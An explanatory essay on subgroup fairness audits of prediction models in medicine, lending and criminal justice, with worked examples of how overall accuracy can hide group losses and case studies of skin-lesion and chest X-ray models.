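# Subgroup fairness audits in medicine, finance and public policy, and whether average gains hide group losses

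## What a subgroup audit measures, and how an average can hide a loss

A subgroup audit compares a prediction system's errors or decisions across groups of people and with the system's overall result. Hospitals use prediction systems to find patients at risk, lenders use them to forecast who will repay a loan, and tax and welfare agencies use them to choose which files to inspect. Developers usually summarize such a system's performance as an average over everyone in a test, which can be high even when the system works badly for some of the people it covers. Machine learning researchers often call the comparison across groups disaggregated evaluation. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that it is a common way to assess fairness in healthcare.

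Institutions often replace a system because a new one is more accurate overall. The new system may still be less accurate for some groups, and most published audits lack the data to check whether it is.

### What goes in and what comes out

An auditor starts with a fixed model, one that isn't retrained during the audit, and test cases with known outcomes that weren't used in training. Each case has a group label, such as the patient's sex or the hospital that treated them. Most models produce a score between 0 and 1, so the auditor also needs a decision threshold, the score above which the system flags a person for treatment, refusal or inspection.

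In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested trained models on three hospital prediction tasks. They ran each model on a fixed test set, then filtered that set to women, children or the oldest patients and recalculated the same measures for each group.

The threshold, the predicted risk above which a model flags a patient, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, audited a model that predicts death within a year among adults with HIV. Only 25 of the 412 patients in their test set died, so a model that flagged nobody would have been 94% accurate but useless. They set the threshold at 0.07, far below the usual 0.5. At that threshold the model was only 65% accurate, but it flagged 15 of the 25 patients who died. It missed 75% of the deaths among women and 33% of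 those among men. Audits typically produce this kind of comparison, but the evidence behind it can be thin. The published rates imply that only four women in the test set died and that the model missed three of them.

### The measures, on one table of counts

In a hypothetical example, a model screens 1,200 people for a disease and gives each person a risk score of either 60% (flagged) or 10% (not flagged).

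| | Larger group (1,000 people) | Smaller group (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease, flagged | 120 | 72 |
| Has the disease, not flagged | 80 | 8 |
| No disease, flagged | 80 | 48 |
| No disease, not flagged | 720 | 72 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. It is 120 of 200 in the larger group and 72 of 80 in the smaller. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags, which is 80 of 800 in the larger group and 48 of 120 in the smaller. Accuracy is the share of all people whom the system classifies correctly.

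AUC (the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate) can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC for all groups combined also counts pairs drawn from different groups, so it is not an average of the groups' separate AUCs.

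Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 60% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people in each have the disease.

Equalized odds requires true and false positive rates to be the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced it as a guard against models "that perform well only on the majority". Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measures how far a system departs from equalized odds by the larger of the gaps in these two rates. In the table, both gaps are 30 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group for which the system is least accurate, which is 72% in the table. Because it is a minimum, it can stay the same from one audit to the next even if a different group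 now has the lowest accuracy.

So an auditor would find a large difference between these two groups in error rates, but none in AUC or calibration. Which group is worse off depends on what the flag leads to. The model misses 40% of the cases in the larger group and only 10% in the smaller, which matters most if the disease is deadly and the follow-up test is harmless. If the flag led to a fraud investigation, the smaller group's 40% false positive rate would be the main concern.

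### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In the table, 20% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group have the disease. This difference alone means that a calibrated model has to place a larger share of the smaller group in its high-risk category. The model therefore catches a larger share of that group's true cases, but also labels a larger share of its healthy members high-risk.

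This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS put black people in its high-risk class nearly twice as often as white people. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings held in the Florida data, and that the one largely explains the other. Write p for the share of a group that has the condition and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have it. Then in any table of counts

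false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

With PPV at 60%, the false positive rate in the invented table is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10% for the larger group and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 40% for the smaller. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, their sensitivity, their false positive rate, or both must differ. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even with equal PPV and equal sensitivity, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

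Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores with any number of levels. Unless prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups, a score cannot meet three requirements at once: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the condition, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. The invented model is calibrated but fails the other two requirements. For example, people with the disease have an average score of 0.40 in the larger group and 0.55 in the smaller. Even nearly meeting all three requires data that nearly fit one of the two special cases. Dropping a requirement does help. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal sensitivity and equal PPV are compatible when the condition is more common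 in one group, as long as false positive rates can differ.

Pfohl and colleagues argue that a gap in error rates between groups is weak evidence of a faulty model. Even the best possible predictor for each group will generally have different true and false positive rates across groups if the groups really differ in their circumstances or health. Equal error rates don't show that a model is sound either, and when the data misrepresent the people on whom the model will be used, it can look well calibrated on the test set and be systematically wrong in practice. I think the argument also favours comparing two models on the same people, because the frequency of the condition is then the same for both models and cannot explain why their results for a group differ.

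### How an average moves

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. It equals the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the population times the accuracy in that group. Take two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population:

| | Larger group (90%) | Smaller group (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 75% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 75 = 79.5% |
| New model | 86% | 70% | 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 70 = 84.4% |

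Overall accuracy rises by almost five points while accuracy in the smaller group falls by five. With these shares, one point gained in the larger group offsets nine points lost in the smaller. Because the larger group gained six points, accuracy in the smaller group could fall by up to 54 points, from 75% to 21%, without lowering the average.

Two models with almost the same average can also differ on many individuals. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) compared COMPAS with a simple count of a defendant's prior offences. COMPAS was 66% accurate and the count 64%, yet the two disagreed on 32% of defendants. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, exactly one is right, so COMPAS alone was right for about 17% of defendants and the count alone for about 15%. Among young men, the racial gap in false positive rates was large under COMPAS and close to zero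 under the count. Differences in reoffending rates cannot explain why the gap was larger under COMPAS, since both predictions concerned the same people.

In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained one model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea without using age or sex, and a second that used both. The overall error rate fell from 20.4% to 19.4% with the second model, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These are errors on the training data, though they report the same pattern on test data. The groups are small, so the increases amount to roughly three extra mistakes among 123 older women and one among 49 young men.

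They constructed an example that shows the mechanism. All young men and old women have the condition, and all old men and young women lack it. A simple model adds a fixed amount to the score for being young and another for being a woman. Each amount has to be big enough on its own to push a person over the threshold, so the model wrongly predicts that young women, who get both, have the condition. A model that ignores age and sex makes 50 errors. Including them reduces the total to 24, but all 24 are young women whom the first model classified correctly.

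### Four different findings

Reports of "bias" in a prediction system may refer to any of four things, and the evidence that each requires is different.

- Standing gap: at one point in time, a system works worse for one group than for another. Example: a model is 86% accurate for men and 80% accurate for women.
- Widened gap: after a change every group does as well as before or better, but the disadvantaged group gains less. Example: accuracy rises from 80% to 86% for men and from 75% to 76% for women.
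- Absolute loss: after a change that raises overall accuracy, predictions for one group are less accurate than before. Example: the smaller group in the table above, which goes from 75% to 70%.
- Outcome loss: after a change that improves prediction, a group receives worse decisions or prices, whether or not predictions about it improved. Example: a lender's new model forecasts default better for everyone, and the lender raises its rates for a group whose risk the old model underestimated.

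Most published audits test one model once, which is enough to establish a standing gap but not a widened gap, an absolute loss or an outcome loss. Those require a before-and-after comparison. The hospital audit by Roller and colleagues and the split by sex in the HIV model both lack one, so we can't tell from either whether women were better or worse served by whatever came before.

A comparison over time may not show whether any group is worse off if it tracks only the gap between groups. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) cites an earlier finding on census data that disparities between groups may grow as training data increase, even when overall accuracy improves. A growing disparity could be a widened gap, in which no group gets worse predictions than before, or an absolute loss, in which one does. Only separate figures for each group, before and after, can show which. The distinction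 matters in deciding what to do next because an absolute loss is in principle avoidable. As Suriyakumar and colleagues observe, the group could keep the model that worked better for it. That remedy requires using group membership to decide who gets which model, which the law forbids in some settings.

A shrinking gap can also be misleading, because it may result from levelling down, which means making results worse for better-off groups without improving them for worse-off groups. Tomar tested a method that sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates, on four prediction tasks drawn from US census surveys. The method lowered both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points, the latter measured across combinations of race and sex.

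When researchers do report how an old and a new model perform for each group, the results are sometimes reassuring. *MOTOR* (2023) compares a large model trained on medical records with an older statistical method, using a measure related to AUC for predicting when an event will happen. The score rose from 0.799 to 0.856 for women and from 0.790 to 0.845 for men. It fell by 0.022 in one group, American Indian or Alaska Native patients, but the 95% confidence interval for that change ran from a fall of 0.209 to a rise of 0.171. That interval is too wide to establish a loss or to rule out a serious one.

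Measuring outcome losses requires another kind of data, because accuracy figures do not show what an institution does with a prediction. Chouldechova considers a simple case where a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the penalty times the difference in their false positive rates. If those rates were 10% and 40% and the penalty were six extra months, such people in the second group would serve 1.8 months more on average than those in the first. If a high-risk rating brought help instead, the same error rates would mean extra support for the second group.

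### Which groups to compare

Most of the literature looks at demographic subgroups, which are defined by a personal attribute such as race, sex, age or skin tone. Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) note in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* that analyses of bias in medical images mostly look at sex and race, sometimes at age, and much less often at anything else.

Context-defined subgroups depend on the circumstances of measurement or decision, such as the position of a scanner, the hospital, the type of insurance or a short credit history. They can matter as much as demographic subgroups. One model that Roller and colleagues audited uses ambulance records to sort emergency patients by urgency. Its sensitivity for the most urgent class was 86% overall but 67% for patients whose age was missing from the record. An audit by race and sex would not have shown this gap. Some researchers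 also use clustering algorithms to find subgroups that nobody had thought to define.

An intersectional subgroup combines two or more attributes, such as Black women or men under 30. The sleep apnea figures show why separate audits by each attribute are not enough. Recombining the published counts shows that the error rate fell from about 28.2% to 27.0% for women as a whole, and from about 14.4% to 13.7% for people over 60. Every group defined by sex alone or by age alone gained from the new model, and the losses among older women and younger men appear only when the two attributes are crossed. However, crossing attributes quickly shrinks the groups. In the HIV data, the smallest group in the worst-looking intersection contained one patient, and Alberola and colleagues rightly treated the result as a warning about the data rather than a finding about the model.

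### When the outcome is missing

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the true outcome for every test case, which is often false. Sometimes the outcome is known only for people who received a certain decision, such as an approved loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" for this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them.

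D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers had decided every past application. When the model would have refused someone an officer approved, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record for people the officers refused, because they never got a loan.

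The larger that second set is, the less a before-and-after comparison can establish. Suppose officers refused, and the model would approve, 8% of a group's applicants, and both kinds of mistake count equally. If all of those applicants would have defaulted, they make the model's error rate 8 points worse relative to the officers', and if all would have repaid, they make it 8 points better. Without further assumptions, the comparison is uncertain by 16 points, which is more than enough to hide a five-point loss like the one in the worked example. The uncertainty is greatest for groups in which the old and new systems disagree most about whom to accept. It also affects lenders and applicants unequally, because a default shows up in the lender's accounts, while a wrongful refusal, which mainly hurts the applicant, doesn't appear in the repayment data.

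## Skin disease: audits by skin tone

Missing outcomes are less of a problem in skin cancer than in lending. A dermatologist who suspects cancer can remove the spot and send it to a laboratory, so auditors have a reliable diagnosis for every biopsied lesion. But until 2021, no public collection combined laboratory diagnoses with photographs of both light and dark skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled the first, the Diverse Dermatology Images set (DDI), and used it to test three existing models in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021).

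### The Diverse Dermatology Images

The team searched Stanford's clinic records from 2010 to 2020 for biopsies of patients who described themselves as Black. Stanford staff photograph every lesion they biopsy, usually with a smartphone held about six inches away, so each laboratory result came with a picture. The team tried to match each lesion on dark skin to one on light skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same gender and similar age, treated within the same three-year period. When they found no exact match, they used a lesion with a similar diagnosis. Two dermatologists then checked each patient's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). In this audit, "light" means types I and II, and "dark" means V and VI.

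The first version had 440 images, including 208 of light skin and 207 of dark skin. The current version has 656 images, 171 of them malignant, according to Carrión and Norouzi (2026) in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*. Judging by the group sizes in their tests, nearly all the added images show medium skin tones.

The matching makes DDI more useful than its size suggests. In the first version, 24% of the light-skin lesions and 23% of the dark-skin lesions were malignant. A difference in cancer rates therefore cannot explain a performance gap between the two groups, as a difference in reoffending rates could in the COMPAS dispute. But DDI also has a selective labels problem, because it contains only lesions that a doctor found suspicious enough to biopsy. Its benign cases are therefore harder to classify than ordinary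 moles.

### What the 2021 audit found

All three models sort lesions into benign and malignant. ModelDerm is an online tool trained on images of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm follows the design of a well-known 2017 skin cancer model, and HAM 10000 is named after the public image collection it was trained on. Both were trained mostly on images of white patients.

| Model | AUC on its own test data | AUC on DDI | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin |
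|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm ranked lesions on dark skin no better than chance. Sensitivity differed even more between skin tones. At the threshold chosen on its original data, DeepDerm caught 69% of the cancers on light skin (roughly 34 of 49) and 23% of those on dark skin (11 of 48). ModelDerm caught 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. HAM 10000's threshold did not carry over to the new photographs, so it classified almost everything as benign and caught 4% of all cancers.

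These are large standing gaps. But all three models also did far worse on DDI's light-skin images than on their own test data, so something besides skin tone also lowered their performance. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was about the same on light skin (0.68) as on dark (0.70), but DeepDerm's sensitivity was still 71% on light skin and 31% on dark.

They also retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to make a model work equally well across groups. Their training images had no skin tone labels, so they used the source of each image as a stand-in. Overall AUC rose slightly, from 0.53 to between 0.54 and 0.57. On dark skin, it stayed at 0.50 with one method and fell to 0.48 and 0.45 with the other two. These drops look like absolute losses, but the overall gains that came with them were no bigger than the variation between training runs. More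 varied training images seem to have worked better than new methods. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, targeted fine-tuning reduced the gap in this audit.

### Models of 2025 and 2026 on similar tests

The three models in that audit are now outdated, but *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of published results, still found a deficit of 0.07 in AUC on dark skin. Some recent models, however, perform best on dark skin.

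Carrión and Norouzi trained a classifier on DDI itself and tested it on images they had held back. It was 89.7% accurate on dark skin, 83.3% on light and 74.6% on medium. They then trained it again on artificial images generated from DDI and balanced by skin tone. Overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.4%, with gains on light and medium skin. Accuracy on dark skin fell from 89.7% to 86.0%, although the project was meant to make diagnosis fairer. This absolute loss was small. Each of the five test rounds had 41 dark-skin images, so the drop amounts to seven or eight extra mistakes in about 205.

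Accuracy is a crude measure here because about 77% of the dark-skin lesions in DDI are benign. Adding the artificial images lowered accuracy somewhat on dark skin but made cancer detection more even across skin tones. Carrión and Norouzi's score for the consistency of the true positive rate across skin tones rose from 58.7 to 81.9.

They found a similar loss when they tested DDI-trained classifiers on photographs from another collection, Fitzpatrick17k. Adding artificial images to the real ones raised overall accuracy from 60.5% to 69.8% but lowered accuracy on dark skin from 72.7% to 54.5%. The published percentages fit a group of only 11 dark-skin images, in which case the 18-point fall would mean two fewer images classified correctly.

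Newer systems can name a disease and explain their reasoning in words. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one with components that specialise by skin tone. On 3,333 images from Fitzpatrick17k, SkinGPT-R1 was about 55% accurate for both type V and type VI skin. MedGemma 1.5, a general medical model, was 31% accurate for type V and 28% for type VI, while GPT-4o mini was 31% and 26% accurate. SkinGPT-R1 was least accurate for the lightest skin, type I, at 41%. On DDI, its worst-group accuracy was 7.1%, against 1.4% for LLaVA-Med, an older medical model. Shen and colleagues correctly describe this as a fivefold improvement, but 7.1% accuracy is too low to be of any use to patients in that group.

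General-purpose models can now come close to dermatologists on average. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, compared three low- and mid-priced models with dermatologists on 78 cases. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, named the same leading diagnosis as a two-dermatologist consensus in 29.1% of comparisons, and a third dermatologist did so in 28.6%. On a looser measure of agreement, the dermatologist scored 74% and the model 68%. Only about 18 of the 78 patients reported skin type V or VI, too few to tell whether the model also comes close to dermatologists on dark skin.

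### What Fitzpatrick type measures

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun, but auditors use it as a colour scale. His first version covered only white people, and Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) note in *Skin Deep* that later versions still represent Black and Asian skin less well. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of fairness audits in healthcare, adds that researchers have questioned how repeatable the scale's labels are.

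The skin-type label also comes from different people in different audits. For DDI, dermatologists checked clinical notes as well as photos. Patients report their own skin type in SCIN, a public collection of phone photos from which Dolphin and Knowles drew their cases. Other teams ask someone to judge skin type from the photo alone.

How much annotators disagree about skin tone depends on how the researcher sets up the task. Barrett and colleagues had 165 people label skin tones while varying the scale, the order of its steps and the kind of picture. The order of the steps and the kind of picture, such as whether it included a face, significantly changed how well the annotators agreed and how sure each of them was. The choice of scale and the annotators' own skin tone made no significant difference. Agreement in one project is therefore a poor guide to agreement in the next, and most projects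 do not publish enough detail for readers to judge. Of 50 computer vision papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, only nine described the labelling in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many images fell under each skin tone.

Disagreement between neighbouring types hardly matters when comparing types I–II with V–VI, because a label would have to be at least three steps off to move a patient from one group to the other. It matters more when the groups are adjacent. Random errors that put patients in the wrong group usually make a gap look smaller than it is. If a tenth of each of two equal groups really belonged in the other, a true gap of 10 points would look like 8.

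### When doctors use the AI

The audits above test models on their own, but in a clinic a doctor usually makes the diagnosis. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. The experiment is especially useful here because each doctor diagnosed the same image before and after seeing the AI's suggestion.

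The doctors saw one photograph at a time with no other information and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The website then showed them a single suggestion from the AI, unless it matched what they had written. They could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. The site then revealed the answer. The 364 images covered 46 diseases. Most showed one of eight conditions that can look different on light and dark skin, such as Lyme disease, whose red ring may appear brown or purple on dark skin. About a third of the images showed skin types V and VI. Groh and colleagues counted types I to IV as light, a wider group than in the DDI audit, but dividing the types elsewhere gave similar results.

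The researchers assigned doctors at random to one of two AI systems. The first was a real neural network that was right on 47% of the images. The second imitated a better future system. To create it, the researchers corrected most of the network's wrong answers, which raised its accuracy to 84%. The real network was fair by the usual test, since its accuracy on the eight main diseases was 58% for dark skin and 56% for light skin.

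Without help, doctors of all kinds were about four points less accurate on dark skin. The real network then improved both specialists and generalists. These figures are for the eight main diseases, among doctors who passed an attention check and completed at least ten images:

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, without AI | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, with AI | 36% | 22% |
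| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, without AI | 37% | 17% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, with AI | 60% | 47% |

The list could hold four diagnoses with AI and three without, but the extra diagnosis explains almost none of the gain. When Groh and colleagues let the AI's suggestion replace the third diagnosis, the figures were still 59% and 46%.

The AI also widened primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five points on both measures. Before they used it, their leading diagnosis was already three points less accurate on dark skin. For dermatologists, the gap did not change by a statistically significant amount.

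The five points measure how much the gap widened. Primary-care doctors still became more accurate on dark skin with the AI's help, though they improved much more on light skin. In the statistical model that Groh and colleagues fitted, the AI raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses by about eight points, and subtracting five leaves a gain of about three points on dark skin. Starting instead from the doctors' raw gain of nine points, and allowing for the share of dark-skin images, gives a gain closer to six.

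Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted generalists to consider diseases they did not know how to rule out on dark skin. Their other figures only partly fit this explanation. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases. They accepted wrong suggestions more often when their own answers were wrong, but replacing one wrong answer with another cannot lower accuracy. The network was about equally good on both skin tones, so the more likely cause is that generalists made less use of correct suggestions on dark skin.

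The network would have passed an audit on its own, and the unequal benefit appeared only when generalists used it. The screen layout also had a large effect. Moving the button that replaced the leading diagnosis to the bottom of the list lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by seven points among primary-care doctors with AI help and by twelve among dermatologists.

The experiment could not measure whether patients fared worse, because nobody in it received treatment. Doctors in a clinic, unlike those in the experiment, can also ask questions and examine the rest of the skin. Before seeing any suggestion, primary-care doctors were 4.4 percentage points more likely to say they wanted a dermatologist's opinion when the patient had dark skin, which might catch some of the missed diagnoses. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, which can be fatal, both primary-care doctors and dermatologists were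 less likely to say they would order a biopsy when the skin was dark.

### Skin tone or a different mix of diseases?

When models trained mainly on pictures of cancer on light skin are used in a general clinic, more of the patients have dark skin, and more have eczema or an infection, than in the training data. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two changes, and argue that the change in diseases matters more.

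They froze four image models, leaving them unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. They scored each classifier by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in each disease class. To measure the effect of unfamiliar diseases, they compared scores on images of skin growths with scores on SCIN, which contains mostly rashes, infections and other noncancerous conditions. To measure the effect of skin tone, they took the difference between the best and worst scores among three tone groups in DDI.

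| Model | Skin growths | SCIN | Fall | Tone gap on DDI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin cancer | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 (0.03–0.28) |
| DermLIP (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 (0.03–0.26) |
| MONET (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 (0.02–0.20) |
| DINOv3 (general images) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 (0.05–0.31) |

The cancer model's balanced accuracy fell by two thirds when the diseases changed. The gaps between skin tones were smaller, and their direction differed between models. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

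A cancer model would be expected to fail at naming diseases it never learned, so Kunwor and colleagues also tested the models without a classifier, by checking whether each one represented pictures of the same condition as similar. The cancer model did this well for growths but barely better than chance for the conditions in SCIN. DINOv3, which had no special training in dermatology, did better on SCIN. Narrow training seems to have discarded the visual detail needed to tell one rash from another.

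The evidence that a cancer model will fail on rashes is convincing, but the broader claim that disease mix matters more than skin tone is much less secure. For the other models, the two effects are about the same size, and for DINOv3 the tone gap is larger. The scales also differ, as Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge. Guessing scores 0.5 on DDI's two classes but only about 0.14 on SCIN's seven categories, so a gap of 0.14 is a larger share of the usable range on DDI. Rescaling each score so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1 gives the cancer model a fall of about 0.49 and a tone gap of 0.28. For DermLIP the order reverses, with a fall of roughly 0.20 and a tone gap of 0.28. The type of camera also changed along with the diseases, since many of the cancer images come from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin, while patients took the SCIN pictures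 with their phones.

The true tone gaps may be smaller than the table suggests, which would strengthen Kunwor and colleagues' case. The difference between a best and a worst group can never be negative, and with only 55 to 77 test images per tone group, chance alone could produce a gap of around 0.1. Both DDI and SCIN come from the United States, though the paper's advice is for clinics in poorer countries. Because the two effects come from separate collections, they cannot show whether an unfamiliar disease is even harder to recognise on dark skin.

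Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, studied the same question with 2,500 patients from 22 clinics around San Francisco. They took a model developed on telemedicine cases and tested it on photographs not used in its development, some taken by patients and some by clinic staff. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. According to Kunwor and colleagues, the errors were related more to the type of skin condition than to patients' demographics. Dolphin and Knowles report that the mix of conditions also mattered more than image quality. The explanation held in these clinics too, which gives it some support, though the move from telemedicine to nearby clinics is a milder change than the one from cancer to rashes. The data are private and again come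 from one part of one country.

If disease mix is the main problem, collecting more pictures of cancer on dark skin will not prepare a model for a clinic where most patients have eczema. Skin tone could still matter, because DeepDerm missed far more cancers on dark skin in DDI, where the light and dark groups were matched by diagnosis.

### Quantus Skin in the Basque Country

The Basque public health service, Osakidetza, has been preparing to use a skin cancer model whose performance on dark skin is unknown. *Mole or cancer?* (2025), an investigation by the Spanish news organisation Civio, describes the plan. Family doctors would send a hospital dermatologist a photograph of a suspicious lesion, along with the model's estimate of how likely the lesion is to be malignant. The estimate would help determine which patients are seen first. In 2022, Osakidetza awarded Transmural Biotech, the developer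 of the model, Quantus Skin, a €1.6 million contract for medical imaging software.

Transmural Biotech first trained the model on about 56,000 images from an international archive of mostly fair-skinned patients, then retrained it on images of 513 patients at a Madrid hospital, all of them white. University researchers and doctors at that hospital later tested the model in a clinical study that the company helped to fund. Its sensitivity for melanoma was 69.1% and its specificity (the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared) was 80.2%. The contract required at least 85% for both. The model missed about 31 of every 100 melanomas, about twice as many as the contract allowed.

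The researchers defended this balance by saying that fewer false alarms would keep specialist clinics from overcrowding. Dermatologists Civio interviewed disagreed, and one wanted a sensitivity of at least 92%. The company's chief executive blamed badly taken photographs and said family doctors in the Basque trials had the same difficulty. If that is right, Osakidetza should compare results by who took the photograph as well as by skin tone.

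The study did not measure performance by skin tone, which its authors listed as a main limitation. It therefore offers no evidence of even an existing gap between skin tones, though there is good reason to expect one. More than 60,000 people from North and sub-Saharan Africa live in the region, but the Basque government states in its register of algorithms that the system needs no measures to promote equality.

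An audit by skin tone would be hard to do locally. According to Civio, the most common skin cancer among Black people is acral melanoma, which grows on the palms and soles and under the nails. A hospital in Seville that developed its own model sees two or three such cases among some 150 melanomas a year. Its doctors left these cases out of the training data and tell colleagues not to use the model on them. One doctor estimated that collecting enough cases would take about 50 years. For this cancer, the effects of skin tone and disease type are hard to separate, because patients with dark skin are also more likely to have the type left out of the training data.

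In February 2025 Osakidetza said Quantus Skin had passed validation and was being integrated into its systems. By the time Civio published its investigation that summer, the service was saying it was still testing the program and would decide based on the results. There seems to have been no public statement since then on whether it went into use, and no published figure for its sensitivity on dark skin.

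## Chest X-rays: audits by patient group and by how the image was taken

Models that read chest X-rays also work better for some groups of patients than for others, even though an X-ray does not show skin colour. Researchers have audited these models often, because several hospitals have published large collections of images. The most widely used are MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels in these collections are less reliable than the biopsy results in DDI. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so anything the radiologists missed is missing from the labels too.

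### The 2021 underdiagnosis audit

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the error of labelling a sick person healthy, which is the most worrying one in a model that helps decide which patients a doctor sees first. They trained one type of neural network on each of the three collections and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. Each image has labels for diseases such as pneumonia, and a "no finding" label if none of them is marked as present.

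The underdiagnosis rate is the share of people with at least one of the diseases whom the model labels "no finding". If 500 women in a test set are ill and the model labels 100 of them "no finding", the rate for women is 20%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call this a false positive rate because they count "no finding" as the positive answer, but it measures missed disease. They used one threshold for all patients and averaged the results of five training runs.

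In the Boston data, the only collection with race and insurance available, the model missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rates of missed disease were highest among people under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. At Stanford, too, the model missed disease most often in women and younger adults. In the NIH data, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and people over 80. But the NIH test set included few people over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its doctors are studying.

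Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the model tended to label these patients healthy, because random error would have raised both rates. Yet a "no finding" result was more likely to be correct for women than for men, and for young people than for old, because disease was less common among women and young people. As with COMPAS, which group appears worse off depends on the measure.

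### Biased model or different patients?

The audit established persistent gaps, but their cause is disputed. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, replied that differences between the patients could produce the same pattern. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, the "no finding" label applies to 7% of white patients and 9% of Asian and Black patients. Among women under 40, it applies to 15% of white, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black patients. With a single threshold, a model that has learned these frequencies will wrongly clear more of the young women who are ill and wrongly flag fewer of those who are healthy. So although the two error rates moving in opposite directions rules out random error, it can't distinguish bias from a difference in how common disease is.

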